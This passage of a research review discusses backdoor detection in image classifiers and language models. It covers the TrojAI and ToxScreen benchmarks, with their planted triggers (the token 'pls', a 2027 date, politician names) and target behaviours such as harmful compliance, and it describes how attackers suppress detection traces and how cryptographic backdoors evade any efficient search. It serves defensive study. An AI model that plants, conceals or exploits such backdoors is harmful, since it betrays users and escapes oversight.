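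The researchers also analysed which properties of a model made detectors fail. For each of 14 good detectors from round 4, they trained a decision tree to predict when the detector would be right, using properties such as the model's architecture and training data. They estimated how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions. Architecture shifted detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The accuracy of the backdoored models mattered more, and less accurate ones were harder to detect.

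Even a collection as large as TrojAI's covers little of what an attacker could do. In round 4, the properties that the programme controlled allowed for about 900 million different models, and the analysis used about 300.

### Other public contests

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a public competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Its detection data covered digits, road signs and two sets of photographs, with one architecture for each task and 250 labelled models per task, half of them backdoored. All the models started from random weights. The researchers who reported gains from sorting weights measured them on this collection, but they did not have the labels for the official test models. They held back 10% of the labelled models for testing, only 25 per task, and averaged the results over several trials.

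The 2023 challenge moved to language models and concentrated on recovering triggers. It covered only backdoors that produce harmful behaviour, so it could not show how detectors handle a model that becomes negative about a person or a subject. Shen and colleagues later used target sentences from the challenge to build some of the backdoors in their tests of BAIT.

A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested whether interpretability tools could help people recognise backdoor triggers. It used 16 backdoors in image classification and 100 human judges. The judges recognised some patch triggers well but failed to recognise style triggers. Trigger inversion is also weak on style triggers when it can recover only a mask and a pattern. A detector can produce informative output that a reviewer cannot identify.

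### ToxScreen's 800 backdoored models

TrojAI's teams could learn from labelled models and, in many rounds, from clean models with the same architecture. A buyer who downloads one language model may have neither. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this situation in *ToxScreen*. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, trigger or reference model, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

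The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, which the researchers made by fine-tuning six language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four kinds of target behaviour:

- complying with harmful requests
- answering in a very negative tone
- labelling harmful messages as safe
- being negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject

In the last case, the subject itself is the trigger. The other triggers include the token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and slang typical of younger users. For the Biden trigger, the researchers used the words "Joe Biden" only for testing, not for training. They also trained each model on the same harmful or neutral requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that it would change its behaviour only when the trigger was present.

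Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For each configuration, the researchers also fine-tuned a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. These clean models serve as a control, which some other experiments lack, but the defender in the benchmark cannot use them.

Hughes and colleagues' results are uneven, although they describe the backdoors as strong. The table shows the highest ASR for each behaviour and model, with the model's size in billions of parameters.

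| Model | Size | Harmful compliance | Wrong safety label | Negative tone | Negative about Musk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 38% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 22% | 100% | 85% | 63% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 | 64% | 100% | 5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 82% | 15% | 71% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 79% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 40% | 96% | 8% | 100% |

Six of the 24 values are below 50%, and two are below 10%. The 7-billion-parameter model with the negative-tone backdoor has almost nothing to detect, so a detector that finds nothing there has hardly failed. Some of the backdoors for harmful compliance also took effect without the trigger. Without it, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45% of harmful requests, so ordinary safety testing would probably have stopped a company from releasing it.

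A detector's score can also depend on how thoroughly the attacker trains the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo, Ren and Jia, 2025), cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that detection performance is highly sensitive to the intensity of poisoning. A benchmark in which every attacker trains the model the same way could therefore make a detector look much more reliable than it is. ToxScreen varies the share of poisoned data, but its detection results do not give each detector's performance separately at 1%, 5% and 10%.

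### Trying every token

The most successful search in ToxScreen was also the simplest. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that produced the target behaviour. This means testing about 3.6 million prompts for each model.

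The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. One trigger for harmful compliance had an ASR of 97% in Llama 3.1, ahead of every other candidate. The matched clean model had no comparable outlier. The 97% is higher than the 82% in the table, possibly because the look-up uses a classifier that detects refusals, while the main evaluation checks whether an answer provides the harmful content.

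The test shows that a defender can recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The candidate pool always contained the trigger, and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one in five chance of including any particular token. A defender could find a single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about five times as much computation, and could repeat the search for different positions. Testing every possible phrase would not work because there are too many combinations.

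A high rank is also less informative when many other tokens have the same effect. In the Qwen3 model with the safety-label backdoor, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The trigger ranked first, but a defender would have had no reason to pick it over the thousands of other tokens that also worked. In Llama 3.1, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In Qwen3, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked 345th.

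These tokens act as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that in another benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, even backdoors with a low ASR could make models much easier to jailbreak. General weakness to jailbreaks is a reason not to use a model, but it is poor evidence of tampering because careless fine-tuning could presumably cause it too.

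Gradient-based search did much worse than the look-up. The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces tokens to make a chosen answer more likely. They ran it for up to 300 rounds, searching for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". GCG found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also pushed the model's activations away from their usual refusal pattern found stronger jailbreaks, but not the trigger.

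Searching by behaviour can find a jailbreak instead of a trigger, which is a weakness of the approach. The optimiser gets the same reward for both, and there are probably many more jailbreaks to find. BAIT and the Microsoft scanner avoid part of the problem because they look for a fixed response, which a jailbreak would not normally produce. ToxScreen has no backdoors with a fixed sentence as the target, so its results provide little evidence of how well either method works.

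### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues then looked inside the models for a difference between triggers and jailbreaks. They first needed a number for how strongly a model is inclined to refuse a prompt. They took the activation h at one layer and position, and measured how far it points in the direction d that usually represents refusal:

B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few blocks of the model, x is the input, and the brackets denote the dot product. For backdoors that affect tone, d is instead the direction for negative sentiment.

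The next step measures how changes to the input alter the effect of the weights on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M is a large matrix of second derivatives. Its largest singular value, σ₁, shows how strongly the input and the weights interact. For each candidate c, the researchers compared σ₁ when c is in the prompt with σ₁ when it is absent:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and one input x, and its refusal score is B = θx. The second derivative of B with respect to θ and x is 1. If adding a trigger changes the score to B = 0.2θx + 3, the derivative falls to 0.2, so ρ is 0.2. The weight that normally controls refusal now has much less influence on the score. A jailbreak might lower B without weakening the interaction between θ and x as much.

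In the experiments, most planted triggers had a high ASR and a low ρ, while most jailbreaks had a higher ρ. Hughes and colleagues suggest keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.8, which they say removes most false candidates and keeps nearly all the triggers. In their earlier post, they report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG.

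The result is promising, but the evidence for a clean separation is limited. The main comparison averages the triggers over all the attacks on each model, which could hide individual triggers that fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. The cut-off is also uncertain, because the paper's method section gives 0.7 but its results use 0.8. A fair test would fix the cut-off in advance and apply it to models that were not used to choose it.

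Another limit is that a defender could discover a backdoor, and roughly what activates it, but easily name the wrong trigger. In Llama 3.1, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the Biden backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%, and had the same low curvature as a real trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

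The researchers also tried a simpler internal check, measuring the size of the refusal direction in each layer, but backdoored and clean models were too similar for a defender to tell them apart. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract about the same benchmark, adds that the activation directions associated with backdoors consistently differ from those for similar bad behaviour without a trigger. A defender who knows what harmful compliance normally looks like inside a model may therefore not recognise it when a backdoor causes it.

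Curvature treats the last few blocks of the model as one unit and does not identify the parts that carry the backdoor, so it is not full component-level inspection. Its role resembles that of Ex-Ray in image classifiers. In both cases, a behaviour-based search finds candidates, and an internal measurement helps to reject false positives.

### Cutting the backdoor out

ToxScreen also tests whether backdoors are confined to small parts of a model. If they are, removing a moderate share of the model's parts should damage the backdoor more than the model's general abilities. Hughes and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or 90% of whole attention heads, whole MLP layers or individual weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25.

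For backdoors that cause harmful compliance, the average attack success rate before pruning was about 21%. Removing half the attention heads reduced it to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers to about 7%. The models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. The researchers conclude that this kind of backdoor uses a sparser circuit than general knowledge does.

The difference is smaller after allowing for guessing. Pruning lowered the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44, which is a drop from 0.33 to 0.19 above chance, so the models kept only about 58% of their measurable knowledge. The backdoor kept 48% of its ASR when the researchers removed attention heads and 33% when they removed MLP layers. The MLP result still supports the idea that the backdoor is more concentrated, but the attention-head result is weak evidence, especially since many of these backdoors hardly worked before pruning.

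Backdoors that change the tone of an answer behaved differently. Removing half the heads or MLP layers reduced their ASR from 46% to about 26%, so they kept about 57% of it, almost exactly the same share as general knowledge. When the researchers removed 90% of the model, MMLU fell to chance but the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%. This could mean that the backdoor is spread throughout the model, or that the language model that judged the tone misread the output of badly damaged models as negative.

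Both results are consistent with DeCNIP, which greatly weakened backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests by changing about 0.1% of its neurons. DeCNIP used a working trigger to choose those neurons, while ToxScreen's pruning methods had no trigger to guide them. A backdoor concentrated in a few hundred neurons can still survive pruning if the defender doesn't know where those neurons are.

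### The comparison nobody has made

No benchmark has yet tested both full circuit analysis and trigger search on the same unlabelled models. TrojAI had unlabelled models, but its rules required automatic detectors, and those that inspected model internals mostly used weight statistics. ToxScreen has suitable language models, but it measures whether a method can recover a known trigger, and its curvature test starts from a list of candidates. The Gaperon studies traced circuits in detail, but the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

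A fair comparison would give both approaches the same models and the same amount of computation, and would give neither the triggers or labels. The clean models would need harmless fine-tuning too, so that neither approach could succeed just by detecting that a model had been modified. The organisers would also have to score whether a method classifies each model correctly separately from whether it recovers the trigger, because a circuit analyst might correctly identify a hidden connection without finding the input that activates it, while a trigger search might return a phrase that produces the suspect behaviour for a reason unrelated to a backdoor.

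Comparing the two approaches would probably take a hundred or more models, which is routine for an automatic scanner but far more than researchers could trace by hand. With only ten clean and ten backdoored models, the estimate for a detector whose true ROC-AUC is 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.1, too large to distinguish it reliably from the summary features (0.75) or ODSCAN (0.93) in TrojAI's object-detection round.

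## How cost and accuracy change with model size

A scanner that works on a small classifier may be useless on a large language model, for more than one reason. The number of possible triggers depends on the vocabulary and the trigger length, not on the model's parameter count. The parameter count affects how long each test takes and how hard a backdoor is to find among the weights. Detectors that learn from examples also need labelled models, which take more compute to train and more storage as they get larger.

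The time per test grows predictably with model size. A typical language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the same test takes roughly 70 times as much computation on a model with 70 billion parameters as on one with 1 billion. Computation grows far more quickly with trigger length than with model size.

### Searching for longer triggers

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 128,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵, possible five-token strings, which is too many to test. The look-up in ToxScreen avoided this by trying only single tokens. It tested 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each, a total of 3.6 million prompts, which would take ten hours at 100 prompts a second. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens in the same way would take about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ prompts and more than 27 years.

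A defender can avoid most of these combinations by building the trigger one token at a time. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a search of this kind. It scores every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best N, tries adding every token to each of them, and continues until longer strings stop scoring better. *CSO-LLM* (2026) gives the approximate cost of such a search as

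K × (𝒯 + N𝒯 · Σⱼ j), with j running from 2 to J

Here 𝒯 is the time needed to score every single token, J is the maximum trigger length, and K is the number of target classes to try. The factor j appears because the new token can go in any of j positions. With one target and N = 10, a two-token trigger takes 𝒯 + 10 × 2𝒯 = 21𝒯. A five-token trigger takes 141𝒯, enough to score about 18 million candidates instead of 3.4 × 10²⁵. At 100 prompts a second and 150 prompts per candidate, this would still take about ten months, so the defender would have to use fewer prompts.

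The search can succeed only if part of the trigger already has some effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and sensitivity to partial triggers. Their backdoored Llama 3.1 models often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while their Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. In a test on Qwen3-4B, *CSO-LLM* reports recovering the phrase "Tell me seriously" with a score of 30 out of 30 when the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned examples, and 25 out of 30 when the labels were correct. These scores apparently count individual tokens across ten models. An attacker who trains a model to ignore incomplete triggers would make the method much less useful.

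Other searches avoid enumeration in different ways. The table compares how many items each examines for a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary.

| Search | What it examines | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive | Five-token triggers | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| One token at a time, N = 10 | Triggers of up to five tokens | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| BAIT | Possible first tokens of the target | 128,000 |
| Gradient search in ToxScreen | Five-token triggers | At most 76,800 |
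| Microsoft scanner | Outputs that may contain the trigger | 510 |

Each round of the gradient search uses one backward pass through the model to estimate which replacement tokens are promising, then tests a batch of 256 strings. Hughes and colleagues limited the search to 300 rounds, or 76,800 strings, and stopped earlier if 40 rounds brought no improvement. The search uses very little compute for such a large space, but it missed every planted trigger.

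BAIT's computation grows in proportion to vocabulary size, while the Microsoft scanner uses 510 outputs regardless of vocabulary size. Both methods save computation by relying on a predictable feature of the attack, which is a nearly fixed output for BAIT and a memorised trigger for the Microsoft scanner.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection of backdoors in large language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They are right about exhaustive search but too pessimistic about backdoors that produce a fixed output, since BAIT had a perfect score on the 12 language models in the TrojAI programme's own test.

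### How long scans take

The benefit of a narrower search was clearest in object detection. Reese and colleagues report that older scanners, including Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation, averaged 50 hours per model in the August 2022 round, which had a 10-minute limit. ODSCAN, which first discards unlikely pairs of classes, finished in a few hundred seconds.

Scan times for language models vary just as widely. *CSO-LLM* compares methods on a small sentiment classifier built from Qwen3-0.6B, using one A100 graphics card. The fastest method took 8 minutes, and the slowest took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours), 175 times as long.

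A model's size on disk can also be a poor guide to scanning time. *LMSanitator* (2023) tests a scanner that looks for the internal output vectors an attacker has linked to triggers. Detection took about 16 minutes for both BERT-large (1.3 gigabytes) and ALBERT-large (68 megabytes). ALBERT's file is small because its layers share weights, but the computer still has to run every layer. Searching for the attacker's vectors took much longer than detection, from about 9 hours for ALBERT-large to 24 for XLNet-large. Checking inputs before use doubled the running time of the finished system, because each input had to go through the language model twice.

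Yan and colleagues cite a maximum time of 2,395 seconds (about 40 minutes) for BAIT in its original evaluation, but they allowed it up to six hours per model in their own tests on code generators. BAIT can stop as soon as it finds a sequence that scores above 0.9, so it may scan only part of the vocabulary for a backdoored model, but it usually has to scan all of it for a clean one. If backdoors are rare, checking a public collection therefore takes almost as long as scanning the same number of clean models.

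Bullwinkel and colleagues note that BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, which may help explain why it timed out on their smallest models. Those Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. But BAIT's original evaluation included Gemma 7B, whose vocabulary is almost as large as Gemma 3's, so differences in hardware or in how the teams ran BAIT probably mattered too.

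Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give a running time for their scanner, but their settings show that the amount of computation depends on the suspected behaviour. When that behaviour is a fixed sentence, the final check tests ten candidates on 24 questions and generates 32 tokens each time, or 7,680 tokens in all. When it is insecure code, the check tests ten candidates on 20 programming tasks with 512 tokens each, or 102,400 tokens. The insecure-code check generates about 13 times as much text for a model of the same size, and the scanner must then analyse the code for vulnerabilities.

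Weight analysis is usually faster, but not always. In six of the seven TrojAI rounds for which Reese and colleagues give total running times, the classifier based on summary features processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. In the seventh, the February 2023 object-detection round, it took 34 hours (123,545 seconds) because it calculated singular values for many large matrices. If that total covers the round's 185 test models, this is about 11 minutes per model. ODSCAN was more accurate in that round, so weight analysis had no clear advantage in speed or accuracy.

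### Why backdoors may be harder to see in larger models

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held constant. They suggest that backdoors are easier to hide in larger models because many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong response to the trigger, while a small model needs larger changes to individual weights.

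A single neuron shows how this could work. Suppose the trigger sets each of the neuron's n inputs to 1, and the attacker needs to raise the neuron's total input by 10. Spreading the change evenly means adding 10/n to each weight. If ordinary weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, then the change relative to normal variation is

(10/n) / 0.05 = 200/n

Every weight moves by two standard deviations with 100 inputs but by only 0.02 with 10,000, which is too little to notice in any one weight. The trigger has exactly the same effect in both cases.

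Detection accuracy depends on the task as well as the model's size. Reese and colleagues argue that a difficult task takes up most of a network's capacity, so a backdoor is more likely to disturb something, whereas an easy task leaves spare capacity. In the Trojan Detection Challenge models, the linear classifier did worse on ResNets that classified photographs into 10 classes than on those that classified them into 100. Sorting the weights closed the gap, so spare capacity had not made the backdoors in the easier task undetectable.

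Reese and colleagues name two other factors that could produce the trend. Larger models have more features, so the detector needs more labelled models to avoid learning coincidences. Different architectures are also hard to compare, and backdoors may be easier to see in ResNet-like networks than in VGG-like ones. Accuracy could therefore drop because the detector has too little training data, even if the backdoor is no better hidden. A convincing test would use versions of one architecture that differ only in size, and would give the detector more labelled models as the number of features grows.

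The spare-capacity argument is also weaker when the defender has the clean model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. Subtracting the clean model's weights leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, so the defender can search for the backdoor in those changes instead of among billions of unrelated weights.

Results from behavioural tests do not show the same decline. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected the fixed-output backdoor in 5 of 6 models with 270 million parameters, 4 of 6 with 1.5 billion, 10 of 12 with 8 billion and all 3 with 14 billion. These models come from different families and the groups are small, so model size could still have a moderate effect. The results suggest that a backdoor can remain easy to expose through a model's outputs even when it occupies a tiny fraction of the weights.

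### The supply of labelled models

TopoTrigger, a TrojAI method for image classifiers, reconstructs several possible patches and trains a classifier to judge them by their shape, colour and effect on the label. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models, so additional models helped less as the training set grew. If this pattern continued, a team that had gone from 100 models to 1,000 would need 10,000 for another gain of the same size.

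A large research programme can afford to train ten thousand small classifiers. For large language models, storage alone would be a problem, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 1,000 complete copies would take up 140 terabytes. Storing only the changes made by fine-tuning can greatly reduce this, but the defender still has to train every model. The advantage of detectors that need labelled models only to set a threshold, or not at all, therefore grows with model size.

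### The cost of inspecting components

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also have more parameters than the model being inspected. An SAE with F features has about 2Fd weights, where d is the number of values in each activation vector. Half of the weights compute the features, and half reconstruct the activations. In the TrojAI experiment on RoBERTa, F was 16,384 and d was 768, which gives about 25 million weights per SAE. The 12 SAEs for one model therefore had about 300 million weights, while the model had about 125 million.

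The same calculation for Qwen3-8B, with about 65,000 features in each SAE and activations of 4,096 numbers, gives more than 500 million weights per layer. SAEs for all 36 layers would have about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself. Training them also requires activations from a large amount of text. At two bytes per number, activations from a billion tokens would take up about 8 terabytes per layer, though researchers can avoid storing them all by using them immediately and then discarding them. Researchers can also avoid training new SAEs for every model by reusing them on fine-tuned versions of the same base model, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

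Tracing a known trigger takes less computation than this might suggest. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. Patching them one at a time on 1,000 passages, as in the study of Gaperon's language heads, would take about a million runs, fewer than the 3.6 million prompts in ToxScreen's look-up. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads would need about five million runs, each with nearly nine times as much computation, or about 44 times as much in total. Testing pairs of heads takes much more computation, because even the smaller model has 523,776 pairs.

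Human judgement is harder to scale than this computation. Researchers have to choose the comparison inputs, decide which effects matter and explain what the important parts do. These choices can change the answer, as the conflicting accounts of the Gaperon heads suggest. Researchers also have far more parts to consider when they don't know the trigger. SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-8B would contain about 2.3 million features. Reading each feature for one minute would take a person 39,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

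### Could AI agents do the inspection?

Language-model agents could do much of this reading quickly, but that would not make the results reliable. If an agent wrongly flagged 1% of the 2.3 million features as suspicious, a reviewer would have about 23,000 false leads. To keep that number below ten, the agent would have to be wrong less than once in 230,000 features. Better descriptions might not solve the problem, because a backdoor can work through parts that also have a legitimate role, as in Gaperon.

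The automated audits from 2025 and 2026 that Hughes and colleagues cite mostly use a trusted language model to examine a suspect model's outputs. In some cases, compromised models produced text disclosing that they had been modified. These audits reduce human work in global behaviour analysis, but they do not test whether an agent can find an unknown backdoor by inspecting circuits or features.

CodeScan already relies on automated judgement, as BAIT sometimes does, and this can introduce its own errors. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid language-model judges in their scanner because they think a judge's assumptions can bias the result. An agent inspecting components would face a harder version of this problem, since it would have to recognise a suspicious mechanism without seeing the harmful output. Its task would be easier after a behavioural search had found a candidate trigger, because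 it could then run the million or so patching tests and check its explanation by switching off the parts it had identified.

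## Attackers who know the detector, and what has been proved

Almost all the detection rates so far come from backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the detector. A real attacker can read the same papers as the defender, and can download and use the scanner to test a model before releasing it.

Every detector relies on some feature that backdoors tend to have because of how attackers usually plant them, such as a small trigger or unusual weights. A backdoor can work without these features, so the attacker also has a lot of freedom.

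### The regularities behind the detectors

| Regularity | Detectors that rely on it | Why a backdoor can do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small trigger | Neural Cleanse, ODSCAN | A trigger can cover the whole image or be a style |
| Fixed output | BAIT, the Microsoft scanner's main test | The target can be a general behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests |
| Memorised data | The Microsoft scanner | A model can learn a trigger without being able to recite the examples that taught it |
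| Unusual weights | Weight statistics | Many different sets of weights give almost the same behaviour |
| Separable activations | FeatureRE, linear probes, mechanistic anomaly detection | The trigger has to change the output, but the activity behind it can resemble ordinary activity |

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as a cycle in which each new detector exploits the traces current attacks leave, and the next attacks suppress those traces.

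Suppressing a trace can have drawbacks for the attacker, though, and a defender who runs several detectors forces the attacker to suppress several traces at once. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had a separate track in which teams tried to build backdoored networks that were hard to tell from clean ones.

### What hiding costs the attacker

In one ToxScreen experiment, Hughes and colleagues acted as attackers and tried to plant backdoors without the shift in clean-input activations that fine-tuning usually causes. They used four models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

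The attempt worked on most of the smaller models when the target behaviour was a negative tone. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, the average ASR was about 68%, and the models rarely turned negative without the trigger. The attempt mostly failed for harmful compliance. The average ASR was 9% (about 12% excluding the 8-billion-parameter model), against 39% for matching backdoors that the researchers planted in the ordinary way. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily learn to stop refusing while its activity on clean inputs stays fixed.

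The training ruined the 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 25% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, which is no better than guessing. A clean model scores about 78%. The backdoor also failed, with an ASR of 1% or less. The researchers used the same settings as for the smaller models, so an attacker who tuned them for the larger model might do better. They do not report how any detector performed on the finished models, so it is unknown whether the successful backdoors are harder to find.

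### What "undetectable" means

Experiments cannot settle whether attackers or defenders would win, because someone may always find a better detector or a better way to hide a backdoor. Cryptographers have tried to prove limits instead. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

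Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h. The dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can reverse h̃'s answer by making a small change to the input. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A flags the two classifiers almost equally often:

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The detector A outputs 1 when it flags a model. The security parameter n can be raised by the attacker to make detection harder, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A detector is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Any efficient detector would therefore have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5.

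Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only query the model, while white-box undetectability covers detectors that have every weight. The white-box guarantee is stricter because a detector with the weights can also run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

### A trigger that no search can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers can use them to build digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to forge one.

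In the backdoored model, a signature checker runs alongside the original classifier, and the model treats part of each input as a possible signature:

- If the signature is valid, h̃(x) is the answer the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, h̃(x) = h(x).

This defeats global behaviour analysis. Each input needs its own signature, which leaves no single patch or phrase to reconstruct. An almost correct signature has no effect, so nothing guides a search towards a correct one, and a successful search would amount to forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with full access to the model, no efficient procedure can find one input on which h̃ and h differ, so trigger inversion fails however good the optimiser. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help, since old signatures do not reveal how to make new ones.

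The proof does not cover a defender who inspects the network for the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the checker, and they acknowledge that someone with the model might work out that it has a backdoor. The defender would not need a working trigger, because honest training of a loan classifier would not produce a signature checker. This is the best theoretical argument for component-level inspection, because inspection might find a backdoor that a behavioural search could not.

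Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep. Such a network would look more like an ordinary trained one, although they could not prove that this hides the checker. They also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive fine-tuning, but a buyer who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that the network had not changed.

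### Hiding from someone who has the weights

The white-box result applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The training algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then leaves them alone. It learns only the output weights wᵢ.

The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data and changes only the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the sign of the answer.

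To find the pattern, a detector would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. This proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can detect slightly more variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

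Under these assumptions, neither weight statistics nor circuit analysis would do better than guessing on these models. But training normally changes all the layers of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive this. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can also obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively, so the key gives its owner little extra power.

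Bogdanov and colleagues prove a white-box limit on detecting backdoors in deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. The limit holds even for detectors with unlimited computing time. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which could cause a false match in a sensitive system, but it does not make the model produce a chosen answer.

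Choudhary and colleagues extend the sparse PCA argument to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They tested three trigger-inversion methods, including Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, and found a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. A defender who had the original could see that the weights had been altered, but could not efficiently tell a backdoor from harmless noise. The backdoored models were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy copy is as accurate as the original, as the proof assumes, the larger drops would suggest a backdoor.

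The results for language models are less complete. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers built into a transformer's weights with cryptographic components, but notes that it is not fully white-box undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss another construction that covers language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

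### Giving the defender the input

A defender who cannot recognise a backdoored model may still be able to recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from a known class F, such as all networks of a certain size.
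2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but can differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function, so this is a white-box game. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew x* in advance could make the two cases identical. For example, if each function in F answers "yes" on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an f that answers "yes" only on x* and an f* that answers "yes" only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that answers "yes" on one random input, together with an unrelated random input. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so a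 guarantee from this game may not protect against an attack that works only for special triggers.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The defender wins almost always when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), because a function that makes such a rare exception has to be unusual for its class.

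In the winning strategy, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns from that sample to predict the answer on the input in question, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a trigger. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has less than a one in five chance of including a changed answer, and the bound in the proof gives a success rate of about 98.5%. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would hold only if the backdoor changed far fewer than one answer in a billion.

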